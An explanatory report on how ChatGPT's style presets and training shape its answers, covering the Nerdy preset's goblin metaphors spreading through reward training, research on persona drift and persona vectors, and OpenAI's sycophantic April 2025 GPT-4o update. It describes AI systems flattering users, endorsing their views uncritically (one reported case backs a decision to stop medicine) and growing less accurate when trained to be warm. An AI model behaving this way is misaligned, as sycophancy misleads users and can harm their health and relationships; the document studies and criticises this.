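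Inertia is harder to judge, because leaving a default alone doesn't prove that a user doesn't mind it. A woman who knows she can turn down the emojis and never does has presumably decided that they aren't worth a minute of her time, and she has little to complain about. But the pension studies found that people also stay with defaults when far more is at stake. If inertia turned out to be common, the default would matter more than the menu, and OpenAI would need a better justification for it than users' ability to change it.

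Some users also tried to change the style and failed. Simo admits that before GPT-5.1, custom instructions "didn't always work the way they should", and that ChatGPT might keep using em dashes after a user told it not to. Anyone who gave up and deleted the instruction now has an empty instructions box, the same as someone who never opened the settings.

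## How training one ChatGPT preset changed answers outside it

Training ChatGPT for one preset can change the answers given to people who never chose it. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI explained how this had happened with Nerdy, a playful, enthusiastic preset it had retired the month before. While training its models for Nerdy, the company had accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The metaphors then appeared in answers to people who had chosen other styles or none.

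### A verbal habit that kept growing

A single mention of a goblin in an answer did no harm. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin", "tragic little digital swamp creature" and the claim that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1, though it says the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed by these increases, which could still have left both words rare.

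The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *the goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". In a Hacker News thread, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one commenter guessed that models tend to use such metaphors because a word like "gremlins" quickly conveys that a system has hidden faults.

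OpenAI investigated again and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in one preset, Nerdy. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)), though a third of all mentions came from outside the preset.

The preset may not explain all of that difference. People who select Nerdy could also be more likely to ask about fantasy games, which often feature goblins. OpenAI correctly points out that a general internet fashion for the word would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT, but this doesn't rule out a difference in what people were asking. To rule that out, the company had to compare answers to the same request.

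### What OpenAI compared in its audit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for giving higher scores to answers with those words. It favoured them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

This is better evidence than the traffic figures because both sides of each comparison have the same task. But the percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. In nearly a quarter of the datasets, the creature words brought no advantage or lowered the score.

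The audit also doesn't show that the words themselves earned the higher score. OpenAI wanted playful language, and playful answers are more likely than dry ones to mention goblins. The goblins may have accompanied other features that earned the higher score. Either way, the model would learn to use them. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model used goblins rather than, say, wizards.

It is also unclear whose taste the reward reflected. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal and doesn't say whether people or a model produced the scores. OpenAI says it rewarded the metaphors "unknowingly", so apparently nobody there had decided that ChatGPT should talk about goblins, although complaints about company taste usually assume that somebody at the company likes the result.

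### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, it tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if the rate with the prompt had risen from 10 to 40 per thousand answers, the rate without it might have risen from 0.5 to nearly 2.

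Unlike the Nerdy prompt, the reward changed the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every answer. A model can learn to restrict a habit to one prompt, but a reward applied only under that prompt does not specifically train it to do so.

The habit could then reinforce itself. Suppose a model writes ten playful answers about cleaning an oven, and two of them mention goblins. If those two get higher scores, the model becomes more likely to mention goblins, and four of its next ten answers might mention them. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. A model that has imitated goblin metaphors uses them more readily, and its own answers may become examples in turn.

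OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that it classed as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the preset. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often once OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without the preset. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

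The figures for individual presets are harder to reconcile with this account. PC Gamer took them from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881 per cent in Nerdy, 737 per cent in Quirky, 265 per cent in Friendly and 64 per cent in Default, and they fell in Efficient and Professional. If PC Gamer read the chart correctly, the word became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default.

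That is far from "nearly the same relative proportion". The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because live ChatGPT adds a different prompt for each preset and its users ask about different things. Still, the spread OpenAI observed in training evidently didn't reach all users equally.

The fall under the Efficient and Professional presets suggests that choosing a sober style partly protected users from a habit that training had strengthened. Users who kept the default style did not get this protection, although most had presumably never asked for a nerdy assistant.

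### A test on smaller models

The goblin case is OpenAI's own account of a single verbal habit in its product. No outside group appears to have replicated it, and nobody could repeat the audit without OpenAI's reward scores and training samples.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same kind of spread in smaller, openly available models. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that always included the word "goblin", using the same system prompt for every example in a given version. They then measured how often the word appeared under that prompt and under others.

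When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. The Llama model mentioned them in 60.1 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and in an average of 50.5 per cent under the others. When the training prompt was Playful Mentor, which sounds like the closest match to Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the rest.

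Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes the default too and the habit spreads; otherwise, the habit tends to stay with the training prompt. The researchers estimated this closeness before training by comparing the model's internal state under each prompt with its state under no special prompt, using 10,000 web texts. Across 15 prompts and four habits, habits generally spread more from prompts closer to the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

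The Playful Mentor result alone would make OpenAI's account surprising, because it suggests that goblins should have appeared mostly within a persona as distinctive as Nerdy. But earlier training can make a habit spread further. When the researchers trained a model to mention goblins first with no system prompt and then under a particular prompt, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This was partly to be expected, because the model had already learned to mention goblins everywhere. More surprisingly, the first round of goblin training also made a different habit spread further. When the researchers next trained the model to be sycophantic under a particular prompt, the gap was 7.4 points instead of 20.7.

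Commercial models go through many rounds of training, and OpenAI reused its models' answers as training examples. Its models may therefore have been more like the models Zhao and colleagues had already trained than like their fresh ones. This makes the spread more plausible but doesn't confirm the cause. The researchers used imitation rather than reward to teach their models to mention goblins, and those models are probably much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT.

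They also tried to keep the habit from spreading to other prompts by penalising the model during training if its answers without a special prompt drifted from the original ones. In the "helpful assistant" test, this cut Llama's average goblin rate under the other prompts from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The result for Qwen was similar. If the method works on large commercial models, a company could train a preset with much less effect on users who haven't chosen it.

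### Who could find the cause and choose the remedy

People outside OpenAI noticed the goblins but had little chance of explaining them. *goblin mode 24 hours later* was posted on the forum LessWrong just before OpenAI's explanation and describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models. Without a system prompt, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. When asked for a favourite word beginning with g and ending with n, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, but GPT-5.5 never did.

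The writer took the results as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause of the goblins, and leaned slightly towards coding personas instead. That was a reasonable guess from a small test, but OpenAI's evidence points to training. OpenAI could compare millions of answers by preset and check how its own reward had scored them.

Outsiders may have had more influence on whether OpenAI explained itself. Staff testing GPT-5.5 in Codex had noticed the goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. People found the instruction and shared it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that companies usually keep system prompts short, so the model would probably mention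 goblins a lot without the instruction. Wired reported on the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

The instruction only suppressed the habit in Codex. To deal with the cause, OpenAI retired the preset, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It announced no public consultation, which seems fine for a verbal tic, since few people would want to vote on one. But these were still decisions about taste, and OpenAI itself says that people differ over whether the goblins were delightful or annoying.

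The remedy also took away a style that some users had chosen, and OpenAI didn't publicly explain the goblins until six weeks later. OpenAI may not have needed to remove the preset, because it could have removed the faulty reward and kept a Nerdy prompt. The company may have had other reasons, such as low use, but the people who liked Nerdy couldn't weigh them.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instructions that suppress mentions of goblins, so users comfortable with a command line could bring them back. ChatGPT's menu has no equivalent option.

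Nerdy affected people who never selected it because of how OpenAI trained it rather than because other users chose it. This complicates the argument that people should choose their own style because the choice affects nobody else. OpenAI applied the reward during training, so the goblin mentions could have spread even if hardly anyone had used the preset, and users have no setting that undoes that training.

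OpenAI could trace this habit because it involved an odd word that is easy to search for. If a reward made a model slightly quicker to agree with people, that habit could spread in the same way, but a search for a few words wouldn't find it.

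## How far a style setting reaches into what a model writes

The goblin habit spread from one preset to others. Other experiments suggest how much selecting a setting changes the phrasing and advice a user gets.

### Recognising a model by its writing

If a model has strong habits, a program should be able to recognise its writing even after someone has told the model to write differently. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to the models then behind ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000. The classifier identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

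They also gave style instructions to four smaller open models. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3 to 93.0 per cent, and asking for plain text without bold or lists lowered it to 91.4. The models followed these instructions, so their answers looked different, but the classifier could still usually identify which model had written them.

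The classifier can tell models apart largely by ordinary word choice. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each answer, it still identified which of the five chat models had written it 88.9 per cent of the time. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude used "the", "and" and "of" much less often than the others. A classifier can rely on habits that no reader would notice or dislike, such as how often a model writes "the", which is a reason not to read too much into the 97 per cent.

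But some of the differences are easy to notice. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (November 2026) gave leading models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without a list to choose from. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. In their explanations, they described GPT models' writing as hedging and aphoristic, Claude's as drily witty with quiet endings, and Gemini's as prone to clichés and piles of adjectives, all traits that readers have opinions about.

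Opus 5.5 almost always recognised the company behind a model released in 2026, but never the exact model. It usually named an older one from the same company. So a company's models seem to keep a similar voice from one release to the next, even though users complain, often rightly, that a new model sounds different.

### What survives a rewrite

Sun and colleagues also had another model reword the answers. Classifiers then identified which chat model had written the original with 91.4 per cent accuracy after paraphrasing and 58.1 per cent after one-paragraph summarising. They concluded that the models differ in what they say as well as how they say it. However, they trained new classifiers on the rewritten text, and these could learn any traces of the original style that were left.

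In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify which of seven models had written passages about financial risk. A classifier trained only on original passages was right for 98.7 per cent of the originals, 53.1 per cent of paraphrased passages, and 29.0 per cent of passages that another model had rewritten in the style of company filings. Guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on examples of these kinds of rewriting scored over 99 per cent, so the rewriting had changed the traces of the original model without removing them.

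Similarly, someone who knows ChatGPT by its cheerful openings might not recognise the Cynical preset at first, but could learn to after reading enough of it.

ChatGPT's formatting and emoji settings probably don't change its writing very deeply. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately they could identify which of eight model families wrote an answer. When they removed the first and last words and all formatting, capitals, punctuation and emojis, a much bigger change than those settings make, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 67.0 per cent. It was still 55.9 per cent when they also had the text fully paraphrased, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

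The kind of request made a bigger difference. A classifier identified the model behind 95.3 per cent of answers that gave advice or argued a case, but only 35.9 per cent of those that rewrote a text. Modarres and colleagues explain that a rewriting task leaves fewer choices open. A person who asks a model whether to leave her job therefore gets more of the company's voice than someone who asks it to tidy a paragraph.

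These experiments distinguish one company's models from another's, but a ChatGPT user needs to know whether Cynical and Friendly are recognisably the same writer. A researcher could test this by training a classifier on default answers from ChatGPT and its rivals, then giving it ChatGPT's answers in each preset. If it still identified the Cynical answers as ChatGPT's, the preset would have left the underlying voice recognisable. Human readers should take the test too, since they are the ones who read the answers.

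### Different models, similar answers

Other researchers complain that models all write the same thing. This can be true even though models are easy to tell apart, because they can express the same ideas in different phrasing.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Software converted every answer into numbers that reflect its meaning and wording, then scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the highest score. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, both produced "Empower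 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Those scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most were to different requests, and any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent above 0.8. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

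There is also no comparison with human writers. In the critics' data, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with people but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

They also tested something close to a preset. Across 12 topics and 15 models, they compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings. The strongest told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. One measure of variety, roughly the number of separate ways the answers differed, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

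Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the share that couldn't be sorted roughly doubled, which makes both results harder to interpret. It would be too confident to say that the ideas stayed the same. Still, telling a model to be a different sort of writer seems to change its wording more reliably than its ideas.

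Training may make answers even more alike. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer in a set, then checked how well the scores from models that rate answers matched those judgments. The match was worse where people's preferences diverged, even when the answers were about equally good overall. Companies use scoring models like these in post-training, so the reward signal may push every answer in one direction even where people differ only in ways Hume would consider blameless differences of taste.

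Switching to another company's model doesn't always free a user from a style they dislike. Someone who left Claude because its dry wit annoyed them could find it again in Kimi K3, for example. Desai and colleagues found that their three best detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that the two models' developers had trained models on Claude's output.

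### Copying one person's style

A user who can't describe her taste can give the model a sample of writing instead, as Claude's custom styles allow. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) concludes that models still struggle to imitate a person's style from samples. In its test, models got a few pieces by an ordinary writer and a summary of a new piece, and had to write the new piece in that person's style. The researchers judged the results partly with software that forensic linguists use to establish authorship.

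Human readers are easier to fool than authorship software. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites studies in which readers failed to spot imitations of individual authors, as well as work by Zeng and Nini, who found that GPT-4o's imitations didn't get past authorship software. For most purposes the human reader matters more, since a colleague who gets an email doesn't run forensic software on it. But the user is the person most likely to notice that something is off, because she knows her own writing best and asked for the imitation.

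Recognising a style seems easier than reproducing it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, according to Desai and colleagues. The subject matter probably helped identify some reviewers. The models also did best with people whose writing was probably in their training data, and Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown. If imitation works the same way, a feature meant to give ordinary users their own voice will succeed more often with "write like a famous columnist" than with "write like me".

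### Personas that wear off

A style instruction can work at first and then lose its effect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. Another study it describes found that models gradually stopped following users' rules about how to behave and returned to their default patterns.

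*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports a similar decline in longer dialogues. The researchers scored how well each model kept to its persona's knowledge, style and character. All three scores fell, and fell further when the user was pursuing a goal than when the conversation was about the persona. The decline wasn't caused by a length limit, because the dialogues were well within what the models could handle.

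The default persona can drift as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal state during conversations in which GPT-5 played the user, with 100 conversations on each of several subjects and up to 15 turns in each. The model stayed close to its usual assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it when the subject was emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware.

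The two results are compatible because they measure departures from different things. In a working conversation, a model may revert from an assigned persona to its default, which then stays stable, whereas in an emotional conversation the default itself may shift. Users who come to an assistant for emotional support probably care most about its manner, but they may get the least consistent one.

Earlier replies can also influence later ones. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model that takes over a conversation from another picks up its predecessor's style, and that the effect was still measurable six turns later. The new model rarely copied phrases word for word. When the researchers rewrote the earlier replies in a third model's style, the new model moved towards that style instead.

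A ChatGPT user who changes preset mid-conversation may not get the full effect of the new style. OpenAI says the new preset applies to existing chats, but the old replies are still there for the model to imitate. Someone who switches to Efficient after 30 chatty answers might do better to open a new chat.

Most of these studies tested invented personas on other models, so they don't show that ChatGPT's presets fade. Companies could also include the user's settings with every message, as the researchers did in the slider experiment.

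### Finding a trait inside a model

Researchers can study a style by looking inside the model as well as by reading its answers. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, presents one of the clearest methods. The paper concentrates on malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, but also includes experiments with traits such as humour and politeness.

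The researchers start with a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of opposing system prompts. For sycophancy, one prompt might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and the other to tell the user the truth even when it is unwelcome. The model being studied answers the same questions under both prompts. A second model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers keep only the answers that match their prompts.

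As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers average the activations over the sycophantic answers, do the same for the honest ones, and subtract the honest average from the sycophantic one. The result is the persona vector, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to more sycophancy.

Suppose a model had only three such numbers. If they averaged (4, 1, 2) in the sycophantic answers and (1, 1, 3) in the honest ones, the persona vector would be (3, 0, −1). To score a new answer, the researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector and add the results. An answer with the state (3, 5, 2) scores 9 + 0 − 2 = 7, while one with (1, 5, 3) scores 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so the first looks more sycophantic. The middle number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both sets of answers.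 Real models have thousands of these numbers in each layer, and researchers usually also divide the score by the vector's length.

The vector is a difference between averages, so it could reflect something incidental, such as sycophantic answers being longer. To check, Chen and colleagues added it to the activations of two small open models as the models generated text. Both flattered people more without being told to, so the vector has at least some causal connection with the trait. This doesn't prove that the vector contains only sycophancy, and adding too much of it can make a model's writing worse in general.

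The method helps explain how a prompted style differs from a trained one. A prompt can move a model's state towards a trait, but only while the prompt is present, whereas training can shift the state the model starts from in every conversation. Chen and colleagues measured such shifts after further training and found that they closely matched changes in the model's behaviour. Some of the changes were unintended. For instance, training on wrong answers to maths problems could increase traits unrelated to maths.

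In experiments on telling models apart by their writing, training changed a model's voice far more than asking for plain text did. Sun and colleagues trained two different untuned models on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier that had told similar models apart 96.5 per cent of the time could tell these two apart only 59.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50. They then trained two copies of one model, each on answers from a different model, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

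If a preset is only a prompt, a user who selects one is mostly changing the model's instructions, while the company can also change the model itself. The company can use a persona vector to find training data that would make a model more sycophantic, or to counteract that change during training. Users of a commercial assistant have no comparable tool, and it isn't clear that many would want one. But it would be useful if someone outside the company could check what "warmer" does inside the model.

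### Does a change of tone change the advice?

OpenAI says that a preset "only guides how ChatGPT communicates", but the advice itself varies somewhat across its own sample answers. The samples respond to a user who wants quick advice before a big presentation. In six of the seven styles, the advice includes breathing. The Efficient answer instead recommends repeating one core message in the opening, body and closing, which is arguably better advice.

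The sample answers also differ slightly on whether a user could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, with "Technically… maybe" in the Default style and "not really" in Candid. On ants that farm fungi, the Efficient answer leaves out the weeding and pest control that the Default answer describes. The presets may not have caused these differences, because there is only one sample per style for each question and a model's answers vary even with the same preset. But style inevitably affects content somewhat, since a shorter answer has to omit something and a blunt one can express less doubt.

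Models have trouble changing only the style of a text they edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked to edit people's writing also changed the argument, and used about twice as much emotional language, both positive and negative. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research in which even requests for "minimal edits" or grammar corrections changed the meaning. The edited texts became more formal and impersonal, and used the first person much less.

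Those experiments concern drafts, which ChatGPT's presets aren't meant to affect. For conversation, the strongest evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025). They further trained five models, including GPT-4o, on ordinary conversations in which the assistant's replies had been made warmer without changing their content. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories.

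The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when users expressed sadness, and it was also larger when users stated a false belief.

Any further training could damage a model, so the researchers also trained some of the models on colder versions of the same conversations. The cold models mostly stayed about as accurate as the originals. The warm models also did nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. So the problem seems to have been warmth itself, or something that came with it in the rewritten conversations. The second possibility is hard to rule out, because if the writers of warm replies tend to agree with people, a model trained on those replies may learn to agree too.

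Setting warmth to "more" in ChatGPT doesn't train a model. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used a system prompt to ask models to be warm, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than when they trained models to be warm. The setting may be safer than the training experiment suggests. But a preset can also involve training, as Nerdy did, and OpenAI trains the default too. A company that makes its default warmer could expose people who never asked for warmth to a greater risk than people take when they turn it up themselves.

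OpenAI could easily test its claim by asking ChatGPT a few thousand medical and factual questions under every preset and warmth setting, with and without a mistaken belief in the user's message, and publishing the error rates. If the rates were within a percentage point of each other, users could choose Friendly without worrying about accuracy. Otherwise, OpenAI should disclose the difference in the setting's description.

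### People like being told they are right

People tend to like sycophancy, which complicates the case for letting users choose their own style. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) tested 11 models and ran experiments with about 2,400 people. According to a summary by Ghosh and colleagues, the models endorsed users' views or actions almost 50 per cent more often than other people did when judging the same situations. People who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also trusted the flattering models more and preferred them.

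This is worse than liking unhealthy food, because people who eat too much cake generally know it is bad for them. A person whose assistant has just agreed that her sister was in the wrong may think she has received a fair judgement, which is partly why she likes the answer. Her preference is therefore poor evidence that the answer was good for her.

Cheng and colleagues also tried giving the same flattering content in a more neutral tone, and it made no difference. This suggests that the harm came from what the assistant said about the user's conduct, so a company could in principle offer a very warm style without letting it change those judgments. But a cool, professional manner doesn't protect users either, and someone who picks Efficient to avoid flattery could still get the same bad advice.

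The finding gives companies a reason to limit users' choices. If people can't easily tell flattery from good judgement, and flattery leaves them worse at dealing with others, a company shouldn't sell them a setting for more flattery. Such a setting would also affect people who didn't choose it, such as the sister a user is quarrelling with.

But the same reasoning could justify almost any decision a company wanted to make, because it sets no obvious limit on when the company can discount what users say they want. If users prefer something that the staff dislike, the staff can say that users don't know what is good for them. They could call a chatty preset pandering, or a gloomy one bad for morale, and remove either in the name of users' welfare.

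Companies are not neutral judges of flattery. Ghosh and colleagues blame excessive validation on design choices meant to keep people using the product, and they cite another study in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them to false beliefs or actions against their own values. If flattery brings people back, the company has a financial reason to leave some of it in the default, so users' liking for flattery is a poor reason to trust the company to restrict it.

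The two readings are compatible if the limit applies only where there is evidence of harm. The evidence on sycophancy concerns agreement and accuracy, so it supports a fixed minimum of honesty that no preset can lower, much as OpenAI's Model Spec already treats perspective more strictly than tone. It gives no reason to stop users from choosing solemn answers, long sentences or a ban on rocket emojis. A company that wants to restrict any of these choices should have to produce separate evidence of harm or admit that the restriction is a matter of taste.

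The minimum should also apply to the default, and outsiders should be able to test it. Letting users ask for more criticism than the default provides is much less risky than letting them ask for less, so if OpenAI ever adds the missing setting for pushback, there is a case for letting users raise it above the default but not lower it.

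## What happened when companies changed the default or withdrew a style

The best-known case of a flattering assistant came from a change to ChatGPT's default that no user had chosen. OpenAI has since removed a model that some people loved, brought it back, and removed it again. In October 2026, it changed the tone for free users but not for most paying users.

### The flattering update of April 2025

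OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit post in which a user said ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. Nobody seems to have verified the post, but an answer like that could do serious harm.

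OpenAI launched the update even though some of its experienced model designers thought it felt slightly off. These designers spend time with each new version before launch, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check" and says involves "judgment and taste". They didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, it had to weigh the designers' doubts against the users' approval, and it went with the users.

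This complicates the complaint about company taste, because the staff's taste was a better guide than the A/B test. But the users in the test had only reacted to the answers they got, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted an assistant that agreed with them more. OpenAI had also decided how much their reactions should count. It had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, and it believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

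OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it. ChatGPT had no presets yet. Anyone who disliked the flattery could write custom instructions against it, but only OpenAI could restore the earlier version.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update quickly. On Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI said the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics were good. It also promised to announce even subtle changes, and said it planned to let interested users test some versions before launch.

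The complaints clearly mattered, but OpenAI was also watching its own data and can reverse a change without a public outcry. In June 2025, it rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected more content flags, which few people outside the company would have known about.

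### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the new model the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5’s downgrades* describes thousands of complaints on Reddit and other sites. The complaints covered more than tone. In one of the most popular posts, a user objected to short replies, a lack of personality and tighter message limits. Another user found GPT-5 worse at following jumps between ideas in a brainstorm, but accepted that its reasoning was fine for mathematics.

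OpenAI seems to have given people little time to adapt. It later said some Plus and Pro subscribers had told it that they needed more time to move creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Free users who had liked it just as much had to subscribe to keep using it.

The protest also changed GPT-5 for people who hadn't joined it, including anyone who had welcomed its cooler tone. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout* relays a CNBC report in which Altman acknowledged complaints that GPT-5 felt colder. OpenAI had quietly made it warmer, and Altman said he liked the new version much better. He had said on X that the change was coming. But OpenAI's model release notes from that period don't mention it, though the company had promised in May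 to announce subtle changes.

GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. It explained that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the 0.1 per cent is a share of all users or only of those whose plans offered GPT-4o. If it covers all users, and one in 20 of them could select the model, then 2 per cent of those who had the option used it on a given day. The absolute number could also be large. Simo had put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million that November, so if half of them opened it on a given day, 0.1 per cent would be 400,000 people.

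Because GPT-5.2 was the default, low use of the old model doesn't prove that everyone else preferred the new one. But only a small minority were still choosing the old model, and OpenAI could reasonably take that into account.

In place of GPT-4o, OpenAI pointed users to the Friendly preset and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The notice reports no test of whether a menu can replace a voice that people miss. OpenAI could have tested this with an unlabelled comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 set to Friendly, with more warmth. The experiments on recognising models by their writing suggest that many of GPT-5.2's habits would have remained under those settings, though they don't show whether GPT-4o's admirers would have minded.

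The replacement soon changed too. In February, three days before the retirement, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more measured, which sounds like a step away from what these users were about to lose. On 11 March, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had presented as an answer to their feedback.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) says that business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks after ordinary subscribers lost it. Developers could still build on the model when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT, so OpenAI was still able to run it and was deciding who should have it.

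There may have been a good reason to keep GPT-4o from people who used it as a companion. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing and notes that some users had become attached to it. Part of what they missed may have been the agreeableness that OpenAI had been trying to reduce since the previous April. But in its January notice, OpenAI cited low usage and a wish to concentrate on newer models, and didn't claim that GPT-4o was harming anyone. If OpenAI thought so, it should have told the people it was asking to switch models.

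### A shorter, less flattering default for free users

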